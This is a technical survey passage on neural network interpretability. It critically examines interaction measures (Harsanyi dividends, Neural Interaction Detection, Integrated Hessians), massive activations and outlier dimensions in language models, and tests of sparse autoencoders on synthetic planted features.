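In the example, the three single effects add up to 3 and the three pairs to 6, which gives $3 + 6 = 9$. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) lists this among seven properties of the dividend. Another is that a variable with the same effect in every context has no interactions. But exact reconstruction isn't evidence about the network, because the formula converts any $2^n$ numbers into $2^n$ dividends and back.

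The number of network runs required per input also grows as $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Ten variables require 1,024 runs, twenty require about a million, and an image divided into 256 patches would require about $10^{77}$. Researchers therefore usually select about ten patches or words and leave the rest of the input unchanged.

### How sparse the interactions are

One empirical claim is that only a few dividends are large. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a network for three-dimensional shapes. They call dividends AND interactions, because each applies only when all its variables are present, and they also use OR interactions, which apply when at least one variable is present. A single OR interaction can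 describe an output that is 1 when any of three variables is present, whereas dividends need seven terms.

Ten variables have 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. Depending on the model, an average of 10 to 79 interactions per input had substantial effects. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the model's outputs for all 1,024 masked versions of an input with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 is perfect.

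Part of this sparsity comes from the fitting procedure. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, an optimiser splits the output into an AND part and an OR part so as to minimise the sum of the absolute interactions. There are twice as many interactions as outputs, so the optimiser can choose among many exact solutions. A high $R^2$ also doesn't show that interactions are needed, because ten terms would be enough to fit a network that only added up ten separate effects. A fairer test would compare the fit with one that uses the separate effects alone.

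Zhang and colleagues argue that sparsity arises when the average output with $k$ variables present increases smoothly with $k$. Their argument depends only on these averages, so, as they point out, it could apply to black-box systems other than neural networks. Sparsity is therefore weak evidence about how a network is organised internally.

They also report that many interactions recur across inputs. For a network that detected glasses in photographs of faces, each divided into nine parts, the 100 most common interactions covered on average 83% of the large interactions in a photograph. But there are only 90 possible AND and OR interactions of one or two parts, so the coverage could be high simply because most large interactions involve few parts.

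### The same pair in different contexts

A second way to define order keeps a pair of variables fixed and changes how much of the rest of the input is present. For a pair $i, j$ and a context $S$ of other variables, the interaction is

$$\Delta v(i,j,S) = v_{ij}(S) - v_i(S) - v_j(S) + v_0(S) ,$$

where the subscript shows which of the two variables are present alongside the context: both, only $i$, only $j$, or neither.

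The multi-order interaction $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ is the average of $\Delta v(i,j,S)$ over all contexts $S$ of $m$ variables. Averaging it over every $m$ from 0 to $n-2$ gives the Shapley interaction index, another measure from game theory.

The two meanings of "order" are easy to confuse. A random context of size $m$ contains a given set $L$ of other variables with probability $\binom{m}{|L|}/\binom{n-2}{|L|}$, so

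$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \sum_{L \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{\binom{m}{|L|}}{\binom{n-2}{|L|}}\, I(\{i,j\} \cup L) ,$$

where terms with $|L| > m$ are zero. For $(a+b+c)^2$, the interaction between $a$ and $b$ is 2 whether $c$ is present or not. For $(a+b+c)^3$, it is 6 without $c$ and 12 with it. A function with only pairwise dividends therefore has equally strong multi-order interactions at every $m$. A "high-order" interaction in this sense need not involve many variables, only a context in which most of them are present.

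### Reading interactions from the weights

Statisticians have looked for interactions since the 1920s, when Ronald Fisher introduced two-way analysis of variance. Methods of this kind test each combination of variables separately, so the number of tests grows exponentially with the order of the interaction. Lasso regression, which shrinks unimportant terms to zero, is faster, but the analyst must list every candidate term in advance. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, avoided both problems by training a network on the data and reading the interactions from its weights.

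Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, relies on the fact that a network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units. If no hidden unit depended on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output would be a sum of functions that each lack one of them, and there would be no interaction. Interacting variables must therefore meet at some hidden unit. The method looks for them in the first hidden layer and scores a set of variables $S$ at unit $r$ by

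$$\omega_r(S) = z_r \min_{i \in S} |W_{ri}| .$$

Here $W_{ri}$ is the weight from variable $i$ to the unit. The factor $z_r$ is an upper limit on how strongly the unit can affect the output. It is the product of the absolute values of all the later weight matrices. The minimum makes the score zero if any of the variables has no connection to the unit.

For each unit, the algorithm scores the set of two variables with the largest weights, then the top three, and so on, and adds up each set's scores over all units. With 30 variables and 140 units, it scores at most 4,060 candidate sets instead of about a billion. Tsang and colleagues train the network with a penalty on the absolute weights, which removes unimportant connections. In one version, separate small networks model the effects of single variables. To decide how many of the top candidates to accept, they add the candidates one by one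 to a simpler model until its predictions stop improving.

A small ReLU network shows what this score can miss. On inputs of 0 and 1, the function

$$\sigma(a+b) + 2\,\sigma(a+b-1)$$

outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4. Both units have weights of 1 from $a$ and $b$, and their outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so the score for the pair is 3. The interaction is 2 and comes entirely from the second unit, because the first unit is linear on these inputs. If we change the −1 to −3, the second unit is never active and the interaction disappears, but the score is still 3 because it ignores offsets.

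The score also ignores signs. Tsang and colleagues note that $\sigma(t) - \sigma(-t)$ equals $t$, so two units can create interactions that cancel exactly, though they consider this unlikely in a trained network. They also found that the method often mistakes $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, which has only pairwise interactions, for a three-way interaction. Correlated input variables can also cause errors.

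### Integrating second derivatives

Neural Interaction Detection gives one ranking for the whole dataset and applies only to plain feedforward networks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which explains a single prediction and works for any network architecture. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and adds up each variable's contribution to the change in output. The contribution of variable $i$ is itself a differentiable function of the input, so one can apply the method again to find how much of it is due to variable $j$:

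$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta .$$

This holds for $i \neq j$. The term $\Gamma_{ii}$ is what remains of variable $i$'s contribution, and all the terms sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

For $(a+b)^2$ at $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of zero, the mixed second derivative is 2 everywhere and the double integral of $\alpha\beta$ is ¼, so $\Gamma_{ab} = \Gamma_{ba} = 0.5$. Both methods account for the whole output of 4, but Integrated Hessians attributes 1 to the interaction, while the Harsanyi dividend is 2. Integrated Hessians assigns the other half of the product term $2ab$ to the separate effects of $a$ and $b$.

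A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, without retraining. As SoftPlus approaches ReLU, the sum of the two interaction terms for the small network above approaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This network has the same outputs as $(a+b)^2$ at the four inputs where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, so it has the same dividend. Integrated Hessians gives the two functions different results because it also uses their outputs at inputs between 0 and 1.

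Integrating along a path helps when the output is flat near the input. Janizek and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two variables is on. Its second derivatives are close to zero at all four possible inputs, so measuring them only there would miss the interaction. Along the path from both variables off to both on, the output rises and then falls, and Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction. On the sentence "this movie was not bad", the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a language model that correctly classified the review as positive. A simpler network, which classified it as negative, had negative interactions such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

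Integrated Hessians handles only pairs of variables. It was slower than existing methods when there were few variables, but it becomes relatively fast when there are many. Janizek and colleagues estimated that approximating the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 inputs with 500 variables would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples for each estimate. Integrated Hessians obtains second derivatives by backpropagation, which graphics processors can do in parallel. The result depends on the baseline, so Janizek and colleagues average over several training inputs when no single baseline is suitable.

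### Tracking interactions through the layers

All these methods need a single output number, but a hidden layer produces a vector. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a linear probe on each layer to do the network's classification task. They hide parts of the input, run the network up to that layer, and use the probe's log-odds for the correct class as $v(T)$. This gives a set of AND and OR interactions for every layer.

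The next step is to compare the interactions at each layer with those at the final output. If an interaction has strength 3 at a middle layer and 2 at the output, 2 counts as shared and 1 as forgotten. If it has strength −1 at the middle layer and 2 at the output, nothing is shared, 1 is forgotten and 2 is new. An interaction counts only if it exceeds 5% of the largest one.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to image classifiers and to language models trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In most of these networks, early and middle layers already had most of the low-order interactions that appeared in the final output, along with many others that later disappeared. The share of interactions that later disappeared rose and then fell with depth, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as later layers removing redundant interactions. High-order interactions appeared later and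 were less complete.

These changes could partly reflect the probes. For a yes-or-no task, the log-odds are $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector. The AND interaction for a set $S$ before any OR terms are separated out is then

$$I(S) = w^\top \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, h(x_T) ,$$

where $x_T$ is the input with only the variables in $T$ present. The sum is a vector that doesn't depend on the probe, and the probe reads only its component along $w$. An interaction can therefore disappear from the score because the next layer's probe has different weights, even if the activations still contain it. Similarly, a "new" interaction may have been present earlier in a direction that the probe ignored.

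High-order interactions are also more sensitive to small disturbances, because a dividend of order $k$ combines $2^k$ outputs. Independent errors of size $\epsilon$ in those outputs produce an error of $2^{k/2}\epsilon$ in the dividend, which is $32\epsilon$ for $k = 10$. Cheng and colleagues account for this by letting the fit adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the complete and the fully masked input. When they added small random noise to the inputs, low-order interactions were more stable than high-order ones, as this calculation suggests. Different networks trained on the same task also had more low-order interactions in common.

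*Hedonic Neurons* (2025) tracks groups of units instead of interactions between input variables. It matches groups in neighbouring layers of a transformer by the strength of the weights between them, to see which groups persist, merge, split or disappear. The paper calls this exploratory because a unit can affect all later layers through the residual stream, but the method considers only the next layer.

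### The interaction bottleneck

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured how multi-order interactions vary with the size of the context. They divided each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and sampled 200 pairs of nearby patches in each of 50 images per dataset. For each pair and context size, they averaged $\Delta v$ over 100 random contexts. They then took the absolute value of each average and averaged these values over pairs and images.

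The interactions were strong when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were present, and weak when about half were. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same U-shaped pattern in vision transformers, language models and networks for three-dimensional shapes. The pattern was visible by the tenth pass through the training data.

Their explanation concerns the gradients during training. The effect of an $m$-order interaction on the weights is an average over $\binom{n-2}{m}$ contexts. If the gradients for different contexts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}$. In the formula that breaks the network's output down into multi-order interactions, order $m$ has a weight proportional to $n-m-1$. Multiplying the two gives the predicted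 learning strength:

$$F^{(m)} \propto \frac{n-m-1}{\sqrt{\binom{n-2}{m}}} .$$

The number of contexts is largest when half of the other variables are present, so gradients cancel most there. For $n = 12$, the predicted strength falls from 1 at $m = 0$ to 0.03 at $m = 6$, then rises only to 0.09 at $m = 10$.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The 2025 version states one of them, that the gradients average to zero, and checks it empirically. But the formula also requires gradients from different contexts to be uncorrelated, even though two contexts of 128 patches may differ in only one patch. If their correlation were 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would stay above $0.1\sigma$ however many contexts were used. It also assumes that $\sigma$ is the same at every order. The proof describes the size of one training step, while the experiments measure interactions after many steps.

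With the true number of patches, $n = 256$, the formula predicts that the strength falls to 6% at $m = 1$ and 0.6% at $m = 2$, but the measured interactions were still strong with a context of up to about 25 patches. Deng and colleagues therefore use a much smaller $n'$ in the formula, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly. The predicted and measured curves then match well, but this would be stronger evidence for the theory if $n'$ had been estimated independently.

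The measurement can also produce low values at middle orders when individual interactions are strong. Suppose every $\Delta v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, whatever the size of the context. With no other patches present there is only one context, so the absolute interaction is 1. Averaging $\Delta v$ over 100 contexts before taking the absolute value reduces it to about 0.08. Random signs alone would cause a sudden drop instead of the gradual decline that Deng and colleagues observed, so they can't be the whole explanation. But the results don't establish whether interactions in half-masked images are weak or merely inconsistent in sign. Averaging the absolute values of $\Delta v$ would distinguish the two.

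Networks can learn middle-order interactions if training encourages them, so the bottleneck is a tendency of ordinary training rather than a limit on what networks can represent. Deng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises interactions of chosen orders. An AlexNet image classifier trained to favour middle orders reached 86.7% accuracy on a standard dataset of small images, compared with 88.5% after normal training. VGG-16, a larger network, reached 90.3%, compared with 90.5% after normal training.

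The choice of orders had more effect on robustness. On census data, deliberately misleading changes to the input reduced a normally trained network's accuracy to 38%. Accuracy fell to 42% in a network with its high-order interactions suppressed, and to 7% in one trained to favour them. The networks with suppressed high-order interactions also had a smaller gap between training and test loss, but this is partly because they fitted the training data less well.

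### Interactions between blocks of a network

In *Do ResNets Route?* (2026), Yan, Chen and colleagues applied the Harsanyi formula to components of the network instead of parts of the input. Each block in a residual network adds its output to a running vector, so an analyst can switch a block off by leaving out that output. Yan and colleagues ran 8-block and 16-block image classifiers with every combination of blocks switched on and off, which took 65,536 runs per image for the 16-block network.

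When the squared interactions were added up for each order, the total was largest at order 5 of 8 in the smaller network and order 10 of 16 in the larger one. This is compatible with the bottleneck because order here means the number of interacting blocks, and there are many more possible sets of medium size than small or large ones.

The position of the peak is also close to what chance would produce. If every combination of blocks gave an independent random output, a dividend of order $k$ would have variance proportional to $2^k$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ blocks, so the expected total is proportional to $\binom{n}{k}2^k$, which peaks at orders 5 and 6 for 8 blocks and at order 11 for 16. A peak at middle orders is therefore not by itself evidence of learned structure.

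The largest interactions differed systematically between predicted classes, although all classes shared a core set, and this is better evidence of structure. Yan and colleagues conclude that different inputs rely on different combinations of blocks, even though the network runs every block each time. They also prove that, in an idealised smooth network, multiplying every block's contribution by a small number $\lambda$ shrinks a $k$-way interaction at least in proportion to $\lambda^k$. In the real networks, scaling down the blocks' contributions shifted the interactions to lower orders but also changed many predictions.

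### Input–output behaviour or internal computation

Harsanyi dividends and multi-order interactions between input variables depend only on the network's outputs for masked inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs therefore have the same interactions, even if their hidden representations differ. Zhang and colleagues accept that the interactions belong to the network as a whole and not to particular neurons. They argue that this may make interactions more fundamental, because different networks share them. But networks that are accurate on the same task have to behave similarly, so their interactions should agree to some extent even if the networks compute their answers differently.

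Neural Interaction Detection computes its scores from a network's internal weights, so two sets of weights that compute the same function can get different scores. Yan and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring the network's computation because it changes internal components. But removing a block gives later blocks activations unlike any they received in training, so the result partly describes how the network behaves when damaged.

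*HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed so that its hidden units compute Harsanyi interactions directly, with at most one interaction per unit. For an ordinary network, an analyst would need further evidence that a particular part computes a given interaction. They could, for example, change that part and check whether the interaction disappears.

A linear probe can sometimes read an interaction between input variables from the activations. In the small ReLU network above, the unit $\sigma(a+b-1)$ is active only when both variables are present. A linear probe on the hidden layer can read this combination from that single unit, although no linear function of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce it.

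## What the activations of trained networks look like

In trained networks, variance differs greatly between units, whereas formulas for random activations usually assume it is about the same. A few units, or a few tokens, have much larger activations than the rest, and these can dominate a cosine similarity, a kernel or a principal component analysis.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

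An outlier dimension is a unit with large activations on most tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight language models (*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, 2025). They ranked the absolute activations of all units over 50,000 text fragments and counted a unit as an outlier if its median was in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 such units, out of several thousand.

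A massive activation is a very large value at one unit and one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the usual criterion of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in a layer, of which at most four were massive. These were always in units 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Neither unit was among the model's ten outlier dimensions under an older criterion.

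*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the huge values to certain units of the residual stream, and the feed-forward block of layer 31 adds nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The blocks in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those units, so the values hardly change. For a few units, the layer 2 block's output is roughly $\lambda (s^\top h)^2$, where $h$ is its input, $s$ a fixed direction and $\lambda$ a very large number. Only tokens whose vectors point along $s$ receive a massive activation, and they receive it in all of these units at once.

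### How large the values are

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Twenty of the models met the criterion for massive activations in at least one layer. The table compares the largest activation in selected models with the median for the same token.

| Model | Largest activation | Median for that token | Ratio |
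|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 | 180 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 |

Qwen2.5-1.5B fails the test despite a peak near 8,000, because the token's other activations are large too. Model size is a poor predictor of the peak across families. The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. Their peaks were 23 and 14 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size in the same families, but two pairs are little evidence, and the models in each pair may also have been trained differently.

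Which unit carries a massive activation depends largely on chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. None of the three units with the largest activations in one version were among the top three in either of the others. In a smaller model, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient would roughly halve the peak.

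The measured size of activations also depends on which tokens the analyst records. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) recorded activations only at the words they were studying, and found maxima of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) included the special marker that opens each text, and found very large activations on it in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. Massive activations usually occur at the first position, and the results probably differ because Llama's tokenizer puts the marker there, while Qwen's adds no marker and leaves that position to the first word of the sentence. The figure of 30 to 40 therefore describes Llama's ordinary words.

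### Effects on cosines, distances and principal components

Take two independent vectors of 4,096 activations with variance 1, and set one coordinate to 100 in both. Their cosine becomes about

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 4096} \approx 0.71 ,$$

although random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found even stronger effects in real models. In one layer of XLNet, an older language model, a single unit accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, removing one unit changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained under 5% of the variance in the old.

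If the unit varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 100, it makes up 71% of the average squared distance between tokens, so a distance-based kernel mostly reflects differences in that unit. The unit also adds noise to a difference in class means. With 100 examples in each class, its sampling error is about 14, while the errors in the other 4,095 units have a combined length of only 9.

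Massive activations affect PCA in a different way, because a single row of the activation matrix can dominate all the others. Let $M$ be the squared length of the largest row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the rest. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other rows align with the largest. For 512 tokens and 4,096 units with variance 1, one activation of 8,000 puts at least 97% of the sum of squares in a single direction.

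In a test on Llama-3-8B, researchers removed what the first feed-forward block adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. They then measured the spread of the representation with an entropy score, which is near zero when one direction dominates. In the middle layers, the score stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. A nearly one-dimensional spectrum can therefore result from a single token.

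Activations can retain information about tokens even when a few principal components account for most of the variance. Li and Subramani found that very few components accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, yet linear probes could still read grammatical properties such as tense and number from the activations of English words with about 90% accuracy or more. Llama and Gemma showed no such collapse, but this may be because their tokenizers add an opening marker and the measurements excluded it.

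### Measured spectra

Apart from single dominant directions, eigenvalues often fall off gradually. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the spectrum of the units inside feed-forward blocks as a power law, $\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the $k$-th largest eigenvalue. It reports that the number of components needed to explain 80% of the variance changes sharply near $\alpha = 1.2$. The formula itself gives a more gradual change. With 3,072 units, explaining 80% of the variance takes about half the components at $\alpha = 0.7$, 18% at $\alpha = 1$ and 4% at $\alpha = 1.2$. A smooth spectrum like this has no obvious cutoff between signal and noise.

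In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compared the attention outputs of a one-billion-parameter Qwen model to the Marchenko–Pastur law. They first gave every unit mean 0 and variance 1 over the 512 tokens of each text to remove differences in scale between units. Much of the structure above the noise edge still came from attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The top component often lined up with the pattern of attention to these tokens. Both this alignment and the variance above the edge were lower after the model multiplied each attention output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue above the edge can therefore reflect how attention heads use an uninformative token.

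The position of the edge also depends on the assumed noise variance. Ettori estimated this variance from a quantile of the measured eigenvalues when compressing BERT and the image classifier ResNet-50. The choice of quantile was a tuning decision that partly set the boundary between signal and noise. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance between size and accuracy, while higher ones discarded too much.

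Effective dimension can describe a network's sensitivity as well as its activations. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes to the first layer's input affect the final residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was 6.7, so the paper concludes that only about seven of 4,096 directions survive. But effective rank, the exponential of an entropy, gives weak directions little weight. If one direction had 90% of the squared sensitivity and 1,000 others shared the remaining 10% equally, the effective rank would be only 2.8.

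### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct activations perfectly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error vector $a - \hat a$, where $a$ is the activation and $\hat a$ its reconstruction, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear regressions on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the autoencoder, the regressions predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector and usually 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

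Missing latents would explain part of this. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, that feature's contribution to the activation ends up in the error, and a linear map can predict that contribution as well as interference allows. Autoencoders also tend to shrink their latents, which would produce predictable errors, but Engels and colleagues found that shrinkage was not the main cause.

By contrast, the part that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant in size in middle layers as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active latents was fixed. A new autoencoder trained on this part reconstructed its input less well than one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Larger and smaller autoencoders also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. If these trends continue, bigger dictionaries alone will not remove the error.

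The remainder is not noise, because both parts of the error harmed the model's predictions in proportion to their size when the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations. Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute over what to compare these errors with. Gurnee found in 2024 that autoencoder errors did more damage than random vectors of the same length. Later work by others found no such difference when the random vectors pointed from one real activation to another, so the errors may be no more harmful than other changes in directions that real activations use.

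### Whether the extreme values are noise

Outlier dimensions have a clear function in several models. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outliers in the last layer of Pythia-12B to zero, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Zeroing the same number of random units changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points in any model. With only the outliers left, Pythia-12B mostly predicted common words such as "the" and "a", and was right 4.7% of the time. The outliers therefore make frequent words more likely, an effect the other units can override. But removing the outliers had almost no effect in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, so units with large activations are not always important for prediction.

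Massive activations hardly depend on the input. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero left the model unable to predict text. The massive activations therefore act as a fixed bias that later layers rely on.

Models differ in how much they depend on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models. Setting the massive activations to zero raised perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B. They found no reliable way to predict which models would be severely affected. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also suppressed massive activations by changing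 the architecture before training, without making the model worse at predicting text. A trained network may therefore depend on massive activations even though the task does not require them.

Massive activations also occur outside transformers. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues found them in the convolutional network ResNet18 and in a simple network trained on handwritten digits (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026).

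### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to drop the affected tokens. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. Dropping only the first token is enough for LLaMA2-13B, but not for LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop can also have massive activations. In a one-sentence prompt, that full stop may be the last token, which many analysts study. Identifying such tokens by the length of their vectors is safer than going by position. Dropping them discards whatever the model computes there, including the bias that other tokens depend on.

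Subtracting the mean activation removes a constant offset and preserves the differences between inputs. The network can still depend on the mean, though. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, removed the average direction from the residual stream at one layer of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. About nine times as many feed-forward units became strongly active, while removing the same amount along a random direction had little effect. The mean also depends on the text. Means computed from prose and from code had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 to 0.84, so subtracting the prose mean from code activations leaves an offset.

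Standardising subtracts each unit's mean and then divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by comparing the cosines between words with human ratings of similarity. Standardising worked best overall. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier units also varied a lot. Replacing each vector's activations with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. These ratings concern word meaning, so the test would not reveal a loss of information about punctuation or position.

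Standardising works poorly if massive activations are still in the data. Suppose a unit's activation has variance 1 on ordinary tokens but reaches 8,000 on one token in 10,000. Its standard deviation is then about 80, and dividing by it almost erases the unit's ordinary variation. The analyst should drop the extreme tokens before standardising.

Removing the top principal components deals with outliers that involve several units, but it can discard real features and requires choosing how many components to remove. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, the last layer of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, agreed poorly with the human ratings. Removing only one gave better agreement.

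Whitening rescales the principal components to have equal variance, but it also amplifies sampling noise. With 10,000 inputs and 4,096 units of pure noise, the sample eigenvalues run from 0.13 to 2.69. Whitening with these eigenvalues gives new inputs a variance of 7.7 along the last component and 0.37 along the first, although both should be 1. When there are at least as many units as inputs, whitening generally makes all pairs of the original inputs equally similar, so a method such as CKA can't distinguish one whitened representation from another.

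The four-sentence example shows how much the choice can matter. The first principal component of the original activations mostly follows sentence length. After standardising, the first component separates French from English without error. After whitening, every direction has the same variance, so there is no first component. Removing the original first component leaves French and English perfectly separable, but no threshold on the remaining values separates long sentences from short ones.

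Unpenalised linear regression makes the same predictions before and after standardising or whitening, as long as there are more inputs than units, because its weights can undo the change. Penalised probes, PCA and kernel predictors generally give different results after either transformation. If a kernel method on standardised activations beats a linear probe on raw ones, the lead may be due to the standardising.

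## Tests on networks and data with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so when two methods find different directions in the same layer, an analyst can't look up which ones are right. Researchers therefore also test methods on cases where they know the answer in advance. These include artificial activations made from chosen directions, small networks whose algorithm someone has worked out, simulated data with known interactions, and sets of networks trained to differ in a known way.

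### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations that fit the superposition hypothesis exactly. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one for each feature. Each activation vector was the sum of a random selection of these directions, 20 on average, with strengths around 1. In one version of the data, every feature was equally frequent. The other version was closer to the uneven frequencies that researchers see in practice, with the most frequent features appearing in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000.

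They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder (TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), each with the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents. TopK limited every input to 20 active latents. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

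Recovery was measured by comparing each planted direction with the closest latent. When features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types of autoencoder almost none. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. Among 3,200 random directions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.34. The three types that recovered almost no features still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

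An explained variance of 0.67 is less impressive than it looks, because a dictionary unrelated to the planted features would come close to it. Take 3,200 new random directions and rebuild each activation from the 20 that are closest to it. Their cosines with the activation average about 0.28. The components along the activation add up, while the rest point in 20 unrelated directions and partly cancel. The sum, suitably scaled, therefore explains about

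$$\frac{(20 \times 0.28)^2}{(20 \times 0.28)^2 + 20\,(1 - 0.28^2)} \approx 0.63$$

of the variance.

The correct dictionary would not do much better with the same simple encoder, so the score hardly distinguishes it from a random one. When 20 of 3,200 features are active in 100 dimensions, interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. With that much interference and 3,180 absent features, only about seven of the 20 highest dot products would belong to features that are present. A similar estimate puts the explained variance at roughly 0.7.

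With unequal frequencies, rare features also contribute very little variance. The frequencies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most frequent fraction $q$ of the features accounts for about $1 - 10^{-4.3q}$ of all activity. That is 50–59% for the top 7–9% of features and 98.6% for the top 43%. The autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. TopK could miss more than half of the features because the missed ones accounted for only about 1.4% of the activity, so giving them latents would have reduced the training loss very little.

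The reason TopK did so well with equal frequencies is less clear. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative dictionaries, but they did not test this. The limit doesn't describe the data better than BatchTopK's rule, because the number of features present varied from vector to vector, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, and only BatchTopK's rule allows for such variation.

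They also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The table shows the results with 20 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Average cosine between a feature and its closest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 |

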